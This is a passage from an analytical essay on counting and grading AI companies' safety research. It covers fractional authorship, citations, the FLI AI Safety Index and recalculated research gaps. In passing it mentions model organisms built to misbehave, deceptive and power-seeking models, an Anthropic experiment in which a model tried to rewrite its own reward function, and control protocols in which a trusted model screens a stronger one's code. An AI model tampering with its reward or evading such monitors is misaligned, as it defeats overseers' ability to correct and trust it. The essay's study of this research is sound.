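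| University, other generative AI | 6,104 | 3,140 | 51% |

Fractional counting cuts the total for company safety papers from 383 to 255, because a third of the authorship belongs to people elsewhere. The total for university safety papers falls further, by nearly half, so the companies' share of all safety papers rises from 33% to 37%.

The last two rows must exclude safety papers, even though the study labels them "All Generative AI", because the four whole-paper figures add up to exactly 9,439, the size of the full dataset. The companies therefore have 2,540 generative AI papers, of which 383, or 15%, are about safety. Taking the label literally would mean dividing 383 by 2,157, which gives 18%. With fractional counting, the correct share is 255 out of 1,527, or about 17%, rather than 20%. The corresponding university share is 12%. A footnote in the working paper gives 16% for companies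 and 12% for universities, which fits the corrected reading.

Fractional counting assumes that every author contributed equally, which is rarely true in machine learning, where the first author often does most of the work. Suppose a doctoral student at Stanford runs a project and nine Google employees advise on it. Google gets 0.9 of the paper under fractional counting and nothing under a rule that goes by the first author. If a Google employee leads the project with nine academics, Google gets 0.1 under fractional counting and the whole paper under the first-author rule. Such cases may roughly cancel out over hundreds of papers, but they may not for a company with five papers in an area.

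When an author lists several affiliations, Strauss and colleagues count only one, and choose one of the eleven institutions they track if any is listed. A researcher at both Oxford and Google DeepMind therefore counts entirely towards DeepMind. This avoids double counting but credits the tracked institutions with some work done elsewhere.

It helps to report both the number of papers and the fractional total for each area, as with the conference tracker's two counts for DeepMind. A company with 12 papers but a fractional total of 2 mostly joins other people's projects, while one with 3 papers and a fractional total of 2.8 has a small programme of its own.

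### Weighting by citations

Strauss and colleagues also weight papers by citations, which puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each far ahead of every university in the study in safety research. By number of papers, only Google DeepMind is ahead. For generative AI as a whole, the average company paper has 78 citations and the average university paper 22. After allowing for subject, they estimate that a company paper has about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with at most 2% for a university paper.

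Citations reflect a paper's influence, which a plain count misses, but for safety research it is often unclear what that influence consists of. A team that uses a preference-training method to make a chatbot more entertaining will cite the same paper as a team that uses it to prevent harm. Citations also favour older papers, since one from 2020 has had five years to collect them and one from March 2025 has had almost no time. An area that companies have just begun to study will therefore look more neglected when measured by citations than by number of papers.

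A few papers can also dominate a company's citation total. Meta and OpenAI each have 64 generative AI papers after fractional counting, but OpenAI's have 17,709 citations and Meta's have 12,584. Microsoft has 369 papers but only 11,973 citations. These differences may reflect two or three famous papers more than the rest of a company's work.

The study's citation data omits InstructGPT, whose roughly 13,000 citations would raise the average for OpenAI's papers from about 280 to about 480. Including it would probably also move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, which has the most citations for safety research in the study. Anthropic's papers on all subjects have 8,127 citations in total, fewer than InstructGPT alone. This assumes the classifier would count InstructGPT as safety research, which is very likely because the scheme's definition of alignment includes making systems "functional, helpful,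 and harmless".

The citation ranking depended on a single missing record and on whether preference training counts as safety research, which is disputed. Anyone who uses citations can reduce this problem by comparing papers only with others from the same year, reporting the median alongside the total, and recalculating without each company's most cited paper. If removing one paper makes a gap appear or disappear, the gap isn't a finding about the company's research programme.

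### Expert grading in the AI Safety Index

Citations and shares of authorship don't measure how good a paper is or whether it would help with a serious risk. One alternative is to ask experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does for whole companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June.

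The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give letter grades to the companies for the domains they know well. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each expert decides how much each one matters. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages those to get each company's overall grade. It publishes the averages and some of the comments, but keeps individual grades confidential.

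Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the Existential Safety domain. The others are the company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of AI systems used internally, and its support for outside researchers. The research indicator includes interpretability, scalable oversight, unlearning, dangerous-capability evaluations, and other work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI. It excludes capabilities-focused research, papers on hallucinations, and model cards.

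The evidence for this indicator is a count of papers. The institute took Stein-Perlman's hand-made list, which runs to July 2025, and extended it to the end of May 2026. Neither the list nor Strauss and colleagues' data is fully independent of Delaney and colleagues' review.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total papers | Existential Safety grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
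| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | D | C |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | F | D+ |

(One passage in the Index gives OpenAI a C+ overall. Its score of 2.28 falls just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, so the C in the results table is probably right.)

The grades don't follow the paper counts. OpenAI has 18 fewer papers than Anthropic but the same grade for Existential Safety, while Google DeepMind has 12 more papers than OpenAI but a lower grade. The two can differ because the grade covers all four indicators, and an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards. The panel found no explicit strategy at any of the three leading companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, they scored above the rest only because of their research records and their support for outside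 researchers. Research therefore seems to have raised their grades, but nobody can tell by how much because it isn't graded separately.

The experts could also question whether a popular line of research was worth pursuing, which a count of papers doesn't measure. One objected to interpretability as a main safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention" and that studying a model's internals ignores the circumstances in which people use it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning met with similar scepticism. An expert with these views may give a company little credit for a long list of papers in both areas, while another might give it a great deal, and the average would hide their disagreement.

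The Index handles two problems with paper counts well. It excludes model cards from the research list but assesses dangerous-capability evaluations in its Risk Assessment domain, so a company still gets credit for tests it reports only when it releases a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a C+ in that domain, and Meta has a D+. The Index also records companies' help for outside researchers, whose papers may be assigned to someone else in a count by company. For example, OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research set up by the UK AI Security Institute. The Index lists mentoring and funding programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no formal ones at Meta.

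A single grade for a company is too coarse, though, for someone looking for neglected research areas. A D+ for Existential Safety doesn't show whether the company does too little on oversight, on unlearning or on neither. It would be more useful for experts to grade each company's work area by area, using the lists of papers from a count, and to grade research separately from strategy. Stein-Perlman tried and failed to find scorers for individual papers, which suggests that grading every paper would be hard to arrange, but a panel could probably manage a sample of five or ten from each area. Publishing the range of grades as well as the average would show where the experts disagreed.

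## Recalculating the reported gaps under other rules

The review by Delaney and colleagues is convenient to recalculate because it has only 80 papers, each in exactly one of eleven areas. They also describe their search well enough for a reader to work out which papers some other rules would have included. The data end in July 2024, so recalculating can show how much the rules matter, but not what companies neglect today.

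### The counts and the three reported gaps

| Area | First version | Corrected version | Corrected share | Expected change in company research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 | 31 | 38.8% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 19 | 23.8% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 8 | 10 | 12.5% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 7 | 9 | 11.3% | No large fall |
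| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 3 | 3.8% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 2 | 3 | 3.8% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 2 | 2.5% | **Reported gap** |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 | 2.5% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1 | 1.3% | **Reported gap** |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 | 0% | **Reported gap** |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0 | 0% | Some increase |
| Total | 61 | 80 | | |

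The correction shows how shares can mislead. Interpretability gained two papers, but its share fell from 27.9% to 23.8% because human feedback gained ten.

Seven areas have three papers or fewer, but Delaney and colleagues reported only three gaps because they left out any area they expected companies to have more reason to study in future.

Delaney and colleagues think companies may be wary of research on model organisms, which are simple models built to misbehave. News of deliberately misaligned models could alarm the public, and good evidence that models are deceptive could lead to new regulation. Courts might also be more likely to find a company negligent if it already knew how its products could go wrong.

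The obstacle for multi-agent safety is that it may be unclear who is to blame when AI systems from several developers interact and cause harm. Safety by design means replacing today's deep learning with something safer in principle, such as a system with a mathematical proof that its risk stays below a set level. This research takes a long time and has to compete with a technology that already works.

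These forecasts are debatable. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that the effect of model organisms on regulation depends on what researchers find. If model organisms proved hard to build, that would suggest alignment is easier than people feared and weaken the case for regulation.

The same reader asked why control was not on the list. Control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code for hidden flaws. The companies had no papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues had found few incentives for them to write any. Their review partly explains the omission by saying that they saw no reason control would conflict with a company's interests, and that they expected companies to take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising. A reviewer who found this unconvincing would report control as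 a fourth gap, using the same counts.

Recounting papers can't settle what companies will want to study. It can only test whether the counts were really low.

### Leaving papers out

A reviewer who considers training on human preferences to be product development might remove all 31 papers on human feedback. A stricter reviewer might also remove robustness and safety evaluations, reasoning that companies need both to sell their products.

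| Area | All 80 papers | Without human feedback (49 papers) | Also without robustness and evaluations (30 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 38.8% | – | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 23.8% | 38.8% | 63.3% |
| Robustness | 12.5% | 20.4% | – |
| Safety evaluations | 11.3% | 18.4% | – |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3.8% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| Honest AI | 3.8% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
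| Safety by design | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Unlearning | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Model organisms | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 80 papers, companies appear to concentrate on human feedback. In the last column, the same 19 interpretability papers make up nearly two thirds of the companies' safety research, and someone who looked only at that column might advise a funder to stay away from interpretability.

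Removing papers multiplies every remaining share by the old total divided by the new one. This factor is 80/49, or about 1.6, for the first exclusion and 80/30, or about 2.7, for both together.

Counting fewer papers in total can remove a gap if the reviewer defines gaps by percentage. If an area counts as a gap when it has less than 5% of the papers, there are seven gaps among the 80 papers, five among the 49 and three among the 30. Power-seeking, honest AI, safety by design and unlearning all stop being gaps, even though the number of papers about them hasn't increased. Only an area with no papers is certain to remain a gap, since its share is always 0%.

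In practice, a reviewer is more likely to remove some of the human feedback papers than all of them. If x of the 31 deal with supervising systems whose work people can't judge, and only those count, the new total is 49 + x and the share for interpretability is

19 / (49 + x)

If 10 of the 31 human feedback papers count as safety research, interpretability has 32% of the total and human feedback has 17%. The review's totals don't show how many of the 31 would count, but removing 13 is enough to make interpretability the largest area.

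### Finding and crediting more papers

Adding missed papers makes less difference to an area that is already large. Adding Arthur Conmy's three clear cases would bring interpretability to 22 of 83 papers (26.5%). Also adding his two more debatable papers would bring it to 24 of 85 (28.2%), and the two DeepMind blog posts he mentioned would bring it to 26 of 87 (29.9%). Human feedback would remain the largest area in all three cases.

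The missed papers matter more for comparing companies. Delaney and colleagues did not update Anthropic's count of 12 when the interpretability total rose to 19. Depending on who wrote the two extra papers, Anthropic has between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63% to 74%. Including Conmy's five papers lowers Anthropic's share to between 50% and 58%.

The effect on multi-agent safety is larger still. Delaney and colleagues cite four papers from their review period, written wholly or partly by DeepMind researchers, that they consider relevant or probably relevant. One is Melting Pot 2.0, two are about norms and cooperation among several agents, and the fourth describes work by DeepMind's game theory team. (The original Melting Pot paper is from 2021, just before the period begins.) If all four counted, multi-agent safety would have 4 of 84 papers, or 4.8%, and would move from joint last to fifth of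 the eleven areas, ahead of honest AI and power-seeking.

No single rule change would include all four papers. Melting Pot 2.0 would be found only with a longer list of search terms. A paper with an outside first author would count only under a more generous rule for crediting companies, unless the company links to it. Someone would also have to read all four and decide whether they are relevant enough to large-scale risks.

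The 4.8% is not a fair estimate because it comes from adding papers to only one area. A wider search would probably find more work on robustness too, and the share for multi-agent safety would fall again. The count is more reliable than the share, because if even one of the four papers is relevant, a count of zero is wrong no matter how many papers turn up in other areas.

A broader inclusion rule can also add papers to a small area. Delaney and colleagues mention a 2024 company paper on making models forget personal data but exclude it under their rule. Counting it would bring unlearning to three papers, the same number as honest AI.

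It is also possible to estimate how much a zero rules out. If a search finds each relevant paper with probability p, and n such papers exist, the chance of finding none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a search has probability p = 0.5 of finding each paper, roughly Conmy's estimate for DeepMind's interpretability papers, it would miss all of 3 papers 12.5% of the time and all of 5 papers 3% of the time. But interpretability has a well-known name, while researchers who study interactions between agents often don't use safety terms at all. If p is only 0.25 for their papers, a search would still miss all of 10 papers 6% of the time. Finding no papers is therefore decent evidence against a large research programme but weak evidence against a small one. The evidence is weaker still if the papers come from one team, because they will tend to use the same vocabulary and a search may miss them all.

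### Moving the boundaries between areas

Power-seeking, honest AI and model organisms are all partly about models that pursue harmful aims or mislead people. If a reviewer merged them, the new area would have 7 papers, or 8.8% of the total. That is close to the 9 papers on safety evaluations, so the merged area would not look like a gap.

One reason to keep model organisms separate is that building a deceptive model on purpose is a distinct method, which a company may avoid for reasons that don't apply to measuring honesty in an existing product. A funder who wants to support that method needs to know that there is only one paper on it. But the boundary is hard to apply consistently. Under power-seeking, Delaney and colleagues discuss an Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, and they note that it overlaps with model organisms. If they filed the paper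 under power-seeking, moving it would raise model organisms from one paper to two and cut power-seeking from three to two.

The count for safety by design depends on a similar judgement. One of the area's two papers is *Discovering Agents*, a DeepMind paper that tries to define formally what an agent is. GPT-4o provisionally labelled it mechanistic interpretability, and the reviewers changed the label to safety by design. Their choice seems right, since the paper is about the theory of agents and not the inner workings of a particular model, but safety by design would have had only one paper if they had kept GPT-4o's label.

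The count of zero company papers on control is hard to interpret because the area had only just begun. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly described its subject as control, a study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. They add that its method, in which a trusted model screens a more capable model's code, resembles earlier research on models that help people evaluate other models. A company paper in that earlier line of research would probably be among the 31 on human feedback. The count for control may therefore be zero only because companies had not adopted the new name by July 2024.

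Splitting an area can create a gap, just as merging areas can remove one. Debate is currently counted within the largest area. If it had its own row, that row might have very few papers, and a funder would see a fourth or fifth gap.

### Comparing the small areas with conference papers

Two larger datasets, one from Silva and Oduro and one from the public conference tracker, have separate counts for some of these areas. Neither has a category for safety by design as a whole, but both have a count for its theoretical part, agent foundations, which is where *Discovering Agents* belongs.

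| Area | Company papers, of 80 | Silva and Oduro, of 2,182 | Conference tracker, of 2,328 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety by design (agent foundations only at conferences) | 2 (2.5%) | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1.3%) | 3 (0.1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 (0.9%) | 45 (1.9%) |
| Control | 0 | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |

These areas are small at conferences too. If companies divided their papers among topics as conference authors do, a set of 80 would contain on average about 0.7 papers on multi-agent safety by Silva and Oduro's figures, or 1.5 by the tracker's. The chance of finding none would be about 50% in the first case and 21% in the second. So even if the count of zero were correct, it would be weak evidence that companies neglect multi-agent safety more than other researchers do.

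The companies have a higher share of papers on model organisms than the conferences do, though this rests on one paper. At the conference rates, 80 papers would include only 0.1 or 0.2 on model organisms. This work may well have been rare among researchers everywhere. If so, an outside funder could still be useful, but not because companies in particular had avoided it.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Both datasets cover authors of every kind, so they can't be used to determine what companies do, and both miss work that appears only on company blogs or as preprints. They also include many papers from after July 2024. The datasets aren't independent, because both cover the three main machine learning conferences and use DeepSeek models to sort papers into similar areas. The same areas are small in both, which is mildly reassuring, but their figures for multi-agent safety differ by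 a factor of more than two.

### A procedure for reporting gaps

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is a useful precedent. It reports that researchers have neglected certain combinations of where an attack strikes an AI agent and how long it takes to unfold. To test this, the reviewers tried every combination of alternative classifications for the eight papers whose classification was least certain. The number of neglected combinations, originally 8, never changed by more than 2. The reviewers listed the eight papers and their alternative classifications in a public file so that others can check them.

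This test takes little effort, and more reviewers should use it, but it covers only the papers they already have. Reclassifying the Anthropic reward experiment, *Discovering Agents* and a few others would not turn any of the small areas in Delaney and colleagues' review into a large one, so the review would probably pass. Multi-agent safety would still have no papers, because the relevant ones never reached classification. A good procedure therefore also has to test the search.

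1. Publish the inclusion rule and every borderline decision. For each disputed paper, give the reason for including or excluding it and the area it would otherwise have gone into.

2. Show how many papers were left after each step. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked Delaney and colleagues for a flow diagram of this kind, which is common in other reviews. It would let readers see whether an area was empty from the start or lost its papers along the way.

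3. Put the number of papers beside every share. One paper is worth 1.25 percentage points in a total of 80 and 3.3 points in a total of 30, so a difference of a few points between areas may come down to one or two decisions.

4. Calculate a strict total and a broad one. The strict total includes only papers that clearly pass a narrow rule and that the company led. The broad total adds the disputed papers and those with any author from the company. An area should also get credit in the broad total for papers whose secondary subject it is, with a note that other areas count them too.

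5. Search again, using different terms and different places. Company websites beyond the main blog are a good start, since the search for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* missed Anthropic's alignment site. An existing list is useful only if someone compiled it separately. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024* drew partly on the spreadsheet from Delaney and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent check.

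6. Call a gap firm only if the area stays below a threshold under both totals and after the second search. The reviewer should choose the threshold beforehand and state it as a number of papers, because a percentage can change when the reviewer removes papers from other areas. Any other low count is an apparent gap, and the reviewer should say which rule it depends on.

The next table follows this procedure as far as the published information allows, with a threshold of three papers. The strict counts exclude *Discovering Agents*, on the assumption that it belongs elsewhere. The broad counts include the four multi-agent papers, the paper on personal data, and the reward experiment, counted as a model organism.

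| Area | Strict count | Broad count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety by design | 1 | 2 | Apparent gap, needs a second search |
| Model organisms | 1 | 2 | Apparent gap, disappears if merged with related areas |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 4 | Depends on search terms and credit rules |
| Control | 0 | 0 | Apparent gap, but the area was new |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3 | Depends on whether work on personal data counts |

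None of the three reported gaps is firm by this standard. The gaps in model organisms and safety by design are better supported than the one in multi-agent safety, because their counts stay low under both totals. A second search could still change that, especially for safety by design. *Discovering Agents* has no obvious safety term in its title, and a search by title would easily miss other papers like it. Someone could check for such papers by searching all three companies' publications for terms such as "agency", "incentives" and "formal verification".
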